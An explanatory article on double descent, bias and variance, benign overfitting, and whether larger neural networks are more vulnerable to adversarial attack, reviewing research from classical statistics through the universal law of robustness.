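# Classical and interpolation regimes of neural networks, and whether larger networks are more vulnerable to adversarial attack

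## Model size, overfitting and adversarial attack: the basic ideas

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are tuned during training until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. The number of parameters is the network's size. Statisticians long advised keeping that number well below the number of examples, because a model with too many parameters fits the random noise in its data along with the pattern. But many large networks fit every training example exactly and still do better on new data than smaller networks do. Security researchers have also found that deliberately changing an input, too slightly for a person to notice, can make such networks give a wrong answer where they had given a correct one. If networks do better on new data as they grow past the point of fitting their training data exactly, do they also become harder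 to fool?

### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Training error is a model's average error on the examples used to fit it. Test error is its expected error on new examples from the same source. Users care about test error, but a training procedure can directly reduce only training error, and doing so does not always reduce test error.

*Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) fits polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 points from the curve sin(5x), with added random noise of standard deviation 0.3. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, so degree stands in for model size. The straight line (degree 1) misses the wave and has high error on both the training points and new ones. Degree 5 follows the wave closely without fitting the noise. Near degree 20, the polynomial has as many coefficients as there are points, so it passes through every point but swings wildly between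 them. Training error is then zero and test error is at its peak. By degree 50, test error has fallen again, a pattern known as double descent.

The textbook account of the fall and rise up to degree 20 splits test error into parts. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and fitting the same kind of polynomial to each. At a given input x, the predictions f(x) scatter around some average, m(x). The bias is the gap between m(x) and the true value g(x). The variance is the average squared distance of the individual predictions from m(x). Writing σ² for the noise level, the part of the labels' variation that the inputs cannot explain, the expected squared error at x is:

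average of (y − f(x))² = (m(x) − g(x))² + average of (f(x) − m(x))² + σ²

or squared bias plus variance plus noise. To prove it, write y − f as (y − g) + (g − m) + (m − f), square the sum and take the average. The cross terms vanish, because the noise in a new label averages to zero and so, by the definition of m, does m − f.

An example with invented numbers shows how bias, variance and noise add up. Suppose the true value at x is 1 and the noise level is 0.09, as in the polynomial example. Straight lines fitted to three training sets predict 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their squared bias is 0.36 and their variance is under 0.01, so the total error, including noise, is about 0.46. High-degree polynomials fitted to the same three sets predict 0.1, 1.2 and 1.7. These predictions average exactly 1, so their bias is zero, but their variance is about 0.45, which brings their total error to about 0.54,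 higher than that of the straight lines.

The U arises because the first few coefficients remove a lot of bias, since each lets the curve follow more of the real pattern, while later ones remove little bias but still add variance. In ordinary least-squares regression with p coefficients and n points, the variance at the training inputs averages σ²p/n. For the 20-point example, that is 0.027 with six coefficients and 0.09 with twenty. The variance can be much larger between the training inputs, because an exact fit to noisy points often depends on huge coefficients that nearly cancel, so a small change in one label moves the whole curve. When a polynomial is fitted to ten noisy points from a sine wave, the largest coefficient in a typical run is about 25 at degree 6 and over a million at degree 9.

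Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied this analysis to neural networks and concluded that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". But as Neal (2019) points out in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, the decomposition shows only that the parts add up to the total error, so it allows bias and variance to fall together. The regression result in which variance rises with every added coefficient assumes that the model has no more coefficients than data points. The U-shaped curve is therefore best read as describing the classical regime, the range of sizes in which a model cannot fit all its training data exactly.

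### Being able to fit the data, and actually fitting it

The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model, trained in a given way, first fits its training data exactly. Models larger than this are in the interpolation regime. As a rule of thumb, *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) puts the threshold where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples times the number of outputs. The paper's experiments include small networks trained on 4,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes, for which the rule gives a threshold of 40,000 parameters. A network with a single hidden layer reaches that size with about 50 hidden units. For ImageNet, a collection of roughly a million photographs in a thousand categories, the rule gives a billion parameters. Many of the networks then used on ImageNet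 had fewer, so even a very large network can be below the threshold, in the classical regime.

The rule is rough and depends on how the model is trained. An overparameterised model has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly, but whether it interpolates depends on what happened in training. Belkin and colleagues note that regularisation, such as stopping training early or penalising large weights, can prevent interpolation and flatten the peak in test error.

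The experiments in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of a training set with random ones. The networks still reached zero training error, but their test error was no better than chance. Networks of the same kind generalise well when the labels are real, so a network can evidently have the capacity to memorise random labels without using it, and its parameter count does not show whether it has. If adversarial vulnerability comes from fitting wrong labels exactly, a huge network that does not fit them exactly should avoid it.

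### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly. When a simple attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the network got 6.4% right.

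The perturbation budget, written ε, is the greatest distance an attacker may move an input. Two common measures of this distance are l2, the straight-line distance, and l∞ ("l-infinity"), the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 distance is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The same ε allows very different changes under the two measures. A digit image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.3 moves the image 0.3 in l∞ distance and 8.4 in l2 distance. The budget must also be small enough that the right answer does not change. Mądry and colleagues remark that an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

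Adversarial risk is the expected error when the attacker does the worst that the budget allows to each test input. With L for the loss (a measure of how wrong an answer is) and δ for the perturbation:

adversarial risk = average over test examples (x, y) of the largest L(f(x + δ), y) with δ no bigger than ε

At ε = 0 this is ordinary test error. For classifiers, experimenters usually report robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the attack. Robust error is the share misclassified. Another common measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that are misclassified after it. Which of two models counts as more vulnerable can depend on the measure. Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 95% to 50% under attack, and model B's falls from 80% to 48%. Model A has the higher robust accuracy, but the attack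 succeeds on 47% of the inputs it had classified correctly, compared with 40% for model B.

### The worst case for a linear model, and its counterpart for networks

For a linear model there is an exact formula for the damage. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Its prediction is w·x, and its error on an example is e = y − w·x. A perturbation δ shifts the prediction by w·δ and changes nothing else, so the attacker wants the largest shift the budget allows, in whichever direction takes the prediction further from y. That largest shift is ε times the dual norm of the weights, D(w), which is the most that w·δ can reach when δ has size 1. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove the result and construct the perturbation that attains it:

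worst-case error = |e| + ε × D(w)

Under an l2 limit on the attack, D(w) is the ordinary length of the weight vector. Under an l∞ limit, it is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can change every input value by the maximum amount at once.

For example, a model might have two weights, 3 and −4, and an error of 0.5 before an attack with ε = 0.1. The length of the weight vector is 5, so an l2 attack raises the error to 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.0. The absolute weights sum to 7, so an l∞ attack raises the error to 0.5 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.2. In the l∞ attack, the attacker lowers the first input by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which lowers the prediction by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

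Even in this formula, increasing size can help or hurt. Ribeiro and Schön describe a case with m inputs, each only weakly related to the answer, where the best predictor gives every input a weight of 1/√m. Its squared test error is 1/m. The weight vector has length 1 for any m, but the absolute weights sum to √m. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 therefore cuts squared test error from 0.01 to 0.0001, leaves the damage from an l2 attack unchanged, and multiplies the damage from an l∞ attack by ten. The example somewhat favors the attacker, since ε stays fixed while the individual input values shrink. It is also limited in what it can show about networks, because a linear model gains a parameter only by gaining an input, which an attacker can also change. A network that classifies 784-pixel images can grow a thousandfold and still have only 784 inputs.

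Networks are not linear, so they require a more general measure than D(w). One such measure is a function's Lipschitz constant, K, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. An attack with budget ε can raise the error to at most |e| + εK. An attacker can reach this bound for a linear model, where K equals D(w), but for a network the bound may be far above the error any attacker can cause, because K is the steepest slope anywhere, including in regions far from any real input.

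The training data also set a lower bound on K. If two training inputs lie 0.1 apart and have the labels 0 and 1, any function that fits both exactly has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10, however many parameters it has. Vulnerability depends on the classifier's lead as well as its steepness. If its score for the correct class exceeds the runner-up's by 2, and that lead can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the answer. A less steep function can be easier to fool if its lead is small enough.

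### Searching for the worst case, and training against it

Computing the Lipschitz constant of a large network exactly is impractical, so experimenters attack the network and see what breaks. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the attacker uses it to climb the loss:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss fastest.
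3. Move every pixel a small fixed step up or down, according to the sign of its gradient. (This is the l∞ version.)
4. Pull any pixel that has moved further than ε back to the limit, and return to step 2.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 on the digits, with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a brightness scale of 0–255. Taking a single step of size ε is the fast gradient sign method, the "simple attack" that reduced the digit classifier's accuracy to 6.4%. Against a linear model under an l∞ budget, that single step finds the exact worst case. A network's slope changes as the input changes, so more steps help.

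PGD searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, but it may not find it. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss. Using more runs and more steps still made the attack stronger. A digit-recognition network they had trained to resist attack kept 93.2% accuracy against one 40-step run, but 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps each. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true figure, so comparing a small network with a large one is fair only if both faced an equally strong attack.

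For each batch of examples, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the altered inputs, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. It generates new attacks for the next batch because the network has changed. With 7 attack steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in normal training. Networks trained only against the one-step method had no resistance to PGD at large perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, a wide network reached 95.2% accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training against PGD. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

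*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that, for linear models, adversarial training minimises the average of (|e| + ε × D(w))² over the training examples. Large weights therefore increase the loss even when the fit is perfect. A model that passes through every clean example has e = 0 but still incurs a loss of ε²D(w)². Fitting the clean data doesn't guarantee fitting its altered versions, and a network may become able to do each at a different size.

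### Four positions on size and vulnerability

Researchers have reached four conclusions about how a network's size affects its vulnerability to adversarial attack. One is that a network needs many more parameters to fit its data smoothly than to fit it at all, so a small network that interpolates must be fragile. Another is that fitting noisy data exactly makes a network vulnerable, because each wrong label it memorises creates a region of wrong answers into which an attacker can push a nearby input. A third is that extra parameters can make adversarial training less effective. The fourth is that size has no fixed effect, and that whether a larger network is easier or harder to fool depends on the data, the training procedure and the type of attack.

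## The evidence for double descent and the conditions it needs

Experiments with images, speech and text have also produced double descent, and for some linear models there are exact formulas for it. The second descent in the polynomial example is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of fitting curves to only 20 data points. The same work shows that double descent needs particular conditions, and that the largest model does not always beat a well-chosen small one.

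### Random features and small networks

Belkin and colleagues, who named double descent, began with a model between linear regression and a neural network. It turns each image into N random Fourier features, which are waves with randomly chosen, fixed directions and frequencies. Training adjusts only the coefficients on these features, so it amounts to linear regression with N inputs. When N exceeds the number of training examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. They chose the set with the smallest l2 norm, or length.

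They trained the model on 10,000 images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. As the number of features N grew, test error followed a U-shaped curve and then rose sharply to a peak at N = 10,000, the interpolation threshold. At the peak, the model could not recognise digits at all. With more features, the error fell quickly to below the bottom of the U. The norm of the coefficients also peaked at N = 10,000 and then shrank. Samples of 10,000 small photographs, house numbers, speech recordings and newsgroup posts gave similar curves.

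Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent by the shrinking norm. A larger N allows more exact fits, so the smallest norm among them falls, and coefficient vectors with smaller norms tend to give smoother functions. In a one-dimensional illustration, they fitted ten points with piecewise-linear features. The rescaled norm was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother.

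Their evidence from neural networks is messier. In networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits, test error peaked near the expected 40,000 parameters. But small networks are hard to train well, because the result depends heavily on the starting weights. To keep training error falling as size grew, the researchers started each network below the threshold from the weights of the next smaller one, and started those above it from random weights. Switching procedures at the threshold could change the curve there, so they also ran the experiment with random starting weights throughout. The results varied much more, but the peak was still visible.

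Researchers had seen the peak before Belkin and colleagues proposed that the double descent curve describes machine learning in general. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) lists earlier appearances of the curve in work on linear models and neural networks, going back to 1989.

### Deep networks, longer training and more data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, tested that proposal on larger networks. They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, at widths up to the standard one, for 4,000 passes through the training data. They used CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. In some runs they assigned random wrong labels to up to 20% of the training images.

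With wrong labels added, test error fell, rose to a peak where training error approached zero, and fell again. The peak also appeared without added wrong labels on CIFAR-100 and in translation transformers trained on 160,000 German–English or 200,000 English–French sentence pairs. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the ResNets' test error only plateaued near the threshold.

Data augmentation, which trains the network on shifted and mirrored copies of each image, moved the peak towards larger networks. So did adding wrong labels or more training examples. All three make the data harder to fit. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore replaced parameter count with effective model complexity, a measure of what a training procedure T can fit:

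effective model complexity of T = the largest n for which T's average training error on n examples is at most ε

They used ε = 0.1. They hypothesize that raising the number of examples the training procedure can fit reduces test error when that number is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, but may reduce or increase test error when the two are close.

If that is right, changing the network's size is only one way to cross the threshold. Training for longer also raises effective complexity, and the researchers found double descent over training time. When 20% of the labels were wrong, small ResNets improved throughout training. Medium-sized ones, which could only just fit the data, improved and then got worse. Large ones improved, got worse and improved again.

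Adding data has the opposite effect to enlarging the model, because a model that could fit a small training set may only just fit a larger one. Some sizes of translation network had a higher test loss when trained on 18,000 sentences than when trained on 4,000.

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principled way to choose ε, no definition of "well below" or "well above", and no full account of what determines the width of the range in between. Their hypothesis predicts roughly where a peak may appear, but predicting its height and width requires a model simple enough to solve.

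### Why the peak falls at the threshold

Suppose each input has p entries, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is β·x plus random noise of variance σ², where β is the vector of true weights. A model with p weights is fitted to n such examples by least squares, and where many exact fits exist it takes the shortest. Belkin, Hsu and Xu prove that its expected squared error on a new input is:

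- for p up to n − 2: σ² + σ²p/(n − p − 1)
- for p from n + 2 upwards: σ² + σ²n/(p − n − 1) + |β|²(1 − n/p)

Between these ranges, the expected error is infinite. The leading σ² is the noise in the new label. The fraction after it is the variance caused by noise in the training labels. The last term, in |β|², is the squared bias (strictly, the bias with the training inputs held fixed). With n = 100, σ² = 1 and |β|² = 1, the formulas give:

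| Weights (p) | Variance | Squared bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

The 11.1 comes from fitting the noise in the 100 training labels. Each training input is a vector in 110 dimensions, and the other 99 inputs span 99 of them, which leaves 11. To fit the noise in one input's label without disturbing the other fits, the model must add a weight vector that lies in those 11 dimensions. If the part of the input lying there has length L, fitting noise of size e takes a weight vector of length e/L, which adds e²/L² to the error on a typical new input. L² follows a chi-squared distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, so the average of 1/L² is 1/(11 − 2), or 1/9. A hundred labels with noise variance 1 therefore add 100/9, or 11.1.

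At p = 100, each input has one dimension to itself, so L is often close to zero and the average of 1/L² is infinite. At p = 1,000, each input has 901 dimensions to itself, so the model can fit the same noise with tiny weights. Below the threshold, the same argument applies to the weights instead of the examples. With 90 weights and 100 examples, each input variable has 11 dimensions that the other 89 variables cannot reproduce, so each weight has an average variance of 1/9, and the total across all 90 weights is 10.

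The earlier formula σ²p/n gives an average variance of only 0.9 at the training inputs when p = 90, so the long weight vectors near the threshold cause most of their error at other inputs.

Deep networks have no such formula, but Nakkiran and colleagues suspect a similar mechanism. According to OpenAI's summary of their work, *Deep double descent*, effectively only one model fits the training data at the threshold, and forcing it to fit slightly wrong labels ruins its predictions on other inputs. The researchers also found that averaging the predictions of several networks helps considerably near the threshold. Averaging reduces variance, so one would expect this if variance causes the peak.

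### When the largest model is the best one

The table shows a second descent, but not a very useful one. Every row above the threshold has a larger sum of squared bias and variance than a model that predicts zero for every input, which has a squared bias of 1 and no variance. The shortest exact fit can use only directions spanned by the training inputs, which on average contain a fraction n/p of the squared length of β, or a tenth at p = 1,000. The model has almost no variance at that size because it predicts close to zero everywhere.

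A stronger signal does not fix this. If |β|² is 25, the sum falls from the peak to about 9.2 at p = 126, then climbs back towards 25. At p = 50 it is still 1.02. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that the lowest error is always in the classical regime when the inputs are independent in this way and the model omits nothing relevant.

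The result changes if small models must leave out relevant inputs. Belkin, Hsu and Xu take 100 inputs that together determine the label, and let the model use p of them chosen at random. With 40 training examples, |β|² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, their formula gives these total errors:

| Inputs used (p) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
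| 100 | 0.67 |

Here the largest model is the best. Inputs left out of the model act as extra noise in the labels, so adding them reduces the noise and gives the model more room to absorb what remains. This result requires that the inputs be added without knowing which ones matter. When Belkin, Hsu and Xu add the most useful inputs first, the best model is again one with no more weights than examples.

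Hastie and colleagues describe another case in which larger models do better. The label depends on a few hidden variables, and each input is a noisy measurement of them, so every added input brings more information about them. For natural choices of the settings, error falls steadily as models grow past the threshold, and the largest models have the lowest error overall, as is often true of neural networks.

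### Benign overfitting

These examples leave open how a model can fit noise exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. This is benign overfitting, and Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it happens for the shortest exact fit. Their answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Suppose the inputs vary a lot in k directions and only slightly in many others. Up to a constant factor, the error caused by label noise is:

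σ² × (k/n + n/R)

R is the effective number of low-variance directions. It equals the square of the sum of their variances, divided by the sum of their squared variances, so if they all have the same variance, R is the number of such directions. With 100 examples, five directions of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.0001, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. With only 200 low-variance directions, n/R alone would be 0.5.

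The exact fit spreads the errors in the labels across the many low-variance directions. A new input barely varies along any of these directions, so the wrong weights there hardly change the prediction. However, the theorem is about ordinary test inputs, and an attacker can deliberately push an input in a direction where ordinary inputs rarely vary.

Many spare directions are necessary but not sufficient. The total variance of the inputs, measured in units of the largest variance in any direction, must also be small compared with n, or the fit will lose the signal. In the example, this total is 6 and n is 100. In the earlier table, the model with 1,000 weights had a total of 1,000. It absorbed the noise well (the bracket gives 0.1, close to the exact 0.11) but lost nine-tenths of the signal.

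Benign overfitting therefore depends on both the data and how one chooses among exact fits. Bartlett and colleagues find that when the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, it occurs only if the variances shrink at a rate within a very narrow range. It arises much more easily in a finite space with far more dimensions than examples. Their proof covers linear regression, so it applies to deep networks only by analogy.

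### What weakens or removes the peak

Double descent is weaker when the labels are cleaner. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports a small peak for five-layer image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the original labels. The peak grew and moved towards larger networks when 10% and then 20% of the labels were altered. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that ResNet18s of every width tested showed no double descent over training time when fewer than 2.5% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong.

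Even without added noise, standard datasets contain some mislabeled and ambiguous images, CIFAR-100 more than CIFAR-10. Nakkiran and colleagues doubt that double descent requires randomness in the labels. If a fixed rule scrambled some labels in a way that the network could not learn, the labels would be predictable in principle, but the network would have the same trouble fitting them. On this view, wrong labels are one way of making the data a poor match for the model.

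Regularisation can remove the peak. Ridge regression adds a penalty to the training error, proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, which discourages the model from using large weights to fit noise. Hastie and colleagues show that, with independent inputs, ridge regression with the best penalty beats the exact fit with the shortest weight vector at every ratio of weights to examples, and the ridge error has no double-descent peak. In the hidden-variable case, the best penalty shrinks to zero for very large models, so that exact fit does as well as ridge regression with the best penalty.

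Early stopping often has a similar effect in deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues report that the peak usually disappears if training ends when test error is lowest. The one exception they found was ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with the original labels, where test error still peaked as model size increased, even when training stopped at that point.

Falling bias may also hide a peak in test error. In 2020 Yang and colleagues measured bias and variance separately in neural networks and found that variance rises and then falls as networks get wider. If bias falls faster than variance rises, test error decreases smoothly with size even though variance peaks. The peak in test error is also narrow, as Belkin and colleagues point out, so an experiment that tests only a few sizes can miss it.

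### Corrupted data and image generators

Two studies from 2026 test when models that fit their training data exactly can still predict well. In *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, Werner (2026) simulated linear regression with 50 training examples and between 5 and 5,000 input variables, of which at most 20 affected the label. Werner added 100 to the labels of 10%, 25% or 50% of the training examples and tested the models on clean data.

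With corrupted labels, error rose all the way to the interpolation threshold and then fell, so there was no first descent. At 5,000 inputs, the minimum-norm exact fit did about as well as one trained on clean labels, and better than methods designed to resist outliers.

The formulas for independent inputs suggest that this apparent resistance to bad data arises because the largest model barely responds to its inputs. With 5,000 inputs, the squared bias is 99% of |β|². When half the labels are wrong by 100, the corruption adds about 50 to that model's error, compared with about 3,400 for a model with 20 inputs. Werner's results on clean data fit this explanation, since the model with 20 inputs beat every model above the threshold when the signal was at least twice as strong as the noise. The recovery was also fragile. When Werner shifted the inputs to average 5 instead of 0, error on corrupted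 labels past the peak was about the same as it had been for small models.

Fitting the training data exactly clearly harms diffusion models, which generate images. One might expect this overfitting to be benign, because training is a regression problem in which the network learns to predict random noise added to each image. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small photographs of faces, pairing each photograph with a fixed set of noise patterns.

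Test error peaked close to where the rule of thumb puts the threshold. One experiment used 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels, with 8 noise patterns each, which gives a threshold of about 16.8 million parameters (2,048 × 8 × 1,024). But after the peak, test error levelled off above its earlier minimum.

This happens because the noisy copies of a photograph form a cluster around it, and a network that fits them all closely learns to turn every noisy image into one of the training photographs. It reproduces its training set instead of generating new faces. Larger networks reproduce it more faithfully, so past the peak their variance falls while their bias stays high. In a simplified model, the harm was already visible with two noise patterns per example, and practical training uses a thousand or more.

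When Urfin and colleagues stopped training early, test error fell steadily as the networks grew, so size alone did not raise the error. A large network stopped early also did better than small ones trained to the end. One measure of image quality still showed double descent, but they suspect this would disappear if they used that measure to decide when to stop.

### What the curve means

Strong evidence shows that test error can fall, rise and fall again. Researchers disagree about whether this overturns anything in statistics, and whether it matters to people who build models.

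In 2023 Curth and colleagues argued that parameter count is the wrong measure of complexity. The curve that Belkin and colleagues drew for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, is a good example. Its horizontal axis shows the number of leaves per tree up to the threshold and the number of trees beyond it. A reader commenting on Hubinger's *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019) noticed that error starts to fall just where the axis changes, and objected that this shows only that averaging helps, which was already known.

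A similar complaint applies to minimum-norm regression, where the parameter count measures different things on either side of the interpolation threshold. Below the threshold, an extra weight lets the model fit more of the training data. Once the model fits all of it, an extra weight only lets it do so with a shorter weight vector.

Double descent might look less strange with a better measure of model complexity than parameter count. In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) propose effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the training data determine. In ResNet18s of growing width, it rose and fell along with test error. It did the same in a linear model with 200 data points, 20 useful inputs and a growing number of useless ones. By such a measure, the largest networks would count as fairly simple.

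Even so, counting parameters differently does not explain why training picks a good fit out of the many available. Which fit it picks can depend on details that seem trivial. Another exchange under Hubinger's post concerned a demonstration of double descent that built its fits from Legendre polynomials. When a reader used ordinary powers of x instead, the fit of degree 100,000 looked worse than the fit of degree 20. Nakkiran, who helped create the demonstration, agreed that the choice of polynomials matters, because it changes which exact fit has the smallest coefficients.

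Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that double descent is not peculiar to deep learning, and the results from linear models confirm this. *Double Descent Demystified*, published in ICLR Blogposts, shows the peak in test error in ordinary linear regression on real data about California housing, diabetes and life expectancy. Deep networks may still have their own mechanisms that favor good fits, which the linear formulas do not capture.

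In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) conclude that explaining the double descent peak for its own sake is of little use to people who build models. Engineers routinely stop training early or regularise in other ways, and the peak then seldom appears. Studies of how error changes with size in language models and image transformers generally do not find one.

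They also give the best reply to their own complaint when they note that attempts to explain the peak produced theory with wider uses. Their examples include methods for setting the learning rate for each layer, a measure of the difference between a model's complexity on training and test data, and the work on benign overfitting and memorisation. Recent additions to the theory include *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026).

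The dispute over parameter count affects how to test whether larger networks are more vulnerable to adversarial attack. Such a test has to track the networks' size, whether they fit their training data exactly, how noisy those data are, and which of the possible exact fits training produced.

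## The view that robust fitting requires many parameters

A model needs roughly one parameter per training example to fit noisy data exactly, but it may need many more to fit the data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a smooth fit takes about d parameters per example when the inputs have d dimensions. A model with enough parameters to interpolate, but too few to do so smoothly, must be steep somewhere, and an attacker may be able to exploit that steepness. On this view, making small interpolating networks larger would remedy their fragility.

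Bubeck and Sellke call their theorem the universal law of robustness because it applies to almost any family of models with adjustable parameters, including deep networks.

### The law and its assumptions

Imagine a model with p parameters and n training examples, whose labels lie between −1 and 1. Even a model that had learned the true pattern perfectly would have an average squared training error of about σ², the noise level. A model with a lower training error must have fitted some of the noise. Let ε be the margin by which its error falls below σ². (This ε has nothing to do with an attacker's budget.) Then, with high probability, the model's Lipschitz constant K, measured in l2 distance, is at least of the order

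(ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. An exact fit has no training error, so ε equals σ² and the bound becomes σ√(nd/p). Halving it takes four times as many parameters.

The law requires noisy labels, because without noise a small family of models might happen to include the smooth function that produced the labels. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. In a problem with two classes, labelled 1 and −1, flipping 3.3% of the labels at random gives a σ of about 0.36.

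The law also requires the size of the parameters to be at most polynomial in n and d. This limit can be large because the bound depends only on the logarithm of parameter size, but the law fails without it. Bubeck and Sellke describe a three-layer network with a single adjustable number that can fit three-quarters of a large set of random labels without being very steep. The adjustable number selects one of 2^(2^d) functions built into the network. With ten input dimensions, that number can have 309 digits, so it can hold far more information than an ordinary parameter.

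The remaining assumption, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs. In many dimensions, a smooth function of a random input is nearly constant. Isoperimetry makes this precise. For any function f with Lipschitz constant K:

chance that f(x) differs from its average by t or more ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cK²))

The constant c depends on the distribution and is 1 for a normal distribution scaled so that inputs have length about 1. With d = 100, a function with K = 1 differs from its average by 0.5 or more on fewer than one input in 100,000. Points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube behave similarly. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions, so the data may form several clusters. If the data lie on a suitably curved surface inside a larger space, d can be the dimension of the surface.

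### Why a small, smooth model cannot fit noise

The proof starts with one function and works up to a whole family. In the simplest case, the labels are coin flips, 1 or −1, and the model must match them exactly. Leaving out constants, the argument runs as follows:

1. Fix one function f before drawing the data. To fit the labels, it must equal 1 at about half of the training inputs and −1 at the rest. Its average is at least 1 away from one of those values, so by isoperimetry a random input gives that value with probability at most exp(−d/K²). About half of the n inputs must do so independently, so the chance that f fits is at most exp(−nd/K²).
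2. Take a family of N functions, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most K. The chance that at least one of them fits is no more than the sum of their separate chances, N × exp(−nd/K²). (This is called a union bound.) It stays tiny unless log N is at least about nd/K².
3. A model with p parameters can produce infinitely many functions, but settings that lie close together produce nearly the same one. It is therefore enough to check a fine grid that covers the parameter space. Because the parameters have limited size, the logarithm of the number of grid points is about p, times a logarithmic factor. Putting p in place of log N gives K ≥ √(nd/p).

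For other labels and for approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke write each label as its true value plus noise. They show that if the training error is ε below σ², the average product of the model's outputs and the noise is almost certainly at least ε/4. A smooth function chosen in advance is very unlikely to match the noise that well, so the union bound and the grid work as before.

For 60,000 training examples, as in MNIST, and inputs with 100 dimensions, the square root takes these values:

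| Parameters | Parameters per example | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (n) | 1 | 10 |
| 600,000 (10n) | 10 | 3.2 |
| 6,000,000 (nd) | 100 | 1 |

Two random inputs here are about 1.4 apart, and a slope of 10 lets the output fall from 1 to 0 in less than a tenth of that distance. The 10 comes from the isoperimetry formula. With K = 1, the chance that an output is 1 or more from its average is at most 2 exp(−50), or about 4 in 10²². With K = 10, the bound is 2 exp(−0.5), which is more than 1 and so doesn't limit that chance.

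The table shows how the bound scales, but its values are not proven minimum slopes. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the bound with explicit constants, in which the leading factor is 1/512. With those constants and 60,000 parameters, the bound in this example is at most about 0.01, even if the labels are pure noise. This adds no constraint, since any function that takes the values 1 and −1 on a sphere of radius 1 has a slope of at least 1 somewhere. Peter did not optimise the constants, so the true minimum may be far higher.

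### How close a model can come to the bound

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound cannot be improved much. They build an exact fit by placing a smooth bump of radius 1 around each training input, with a height equal to that input's label. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always more than 1 apart, so no bump reaches another training input. Storing the n inputs and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, and the slope stays below a fixed constant. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first gives smaller models, whose slopes scale as √(nd/p).

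A smooth exact fit therefore exists, and small models that fit the data exactly are steep only because they cannot represent it. When two nearby training inputs have different labels, however, every exact fit is steep, regardless of the model's size.

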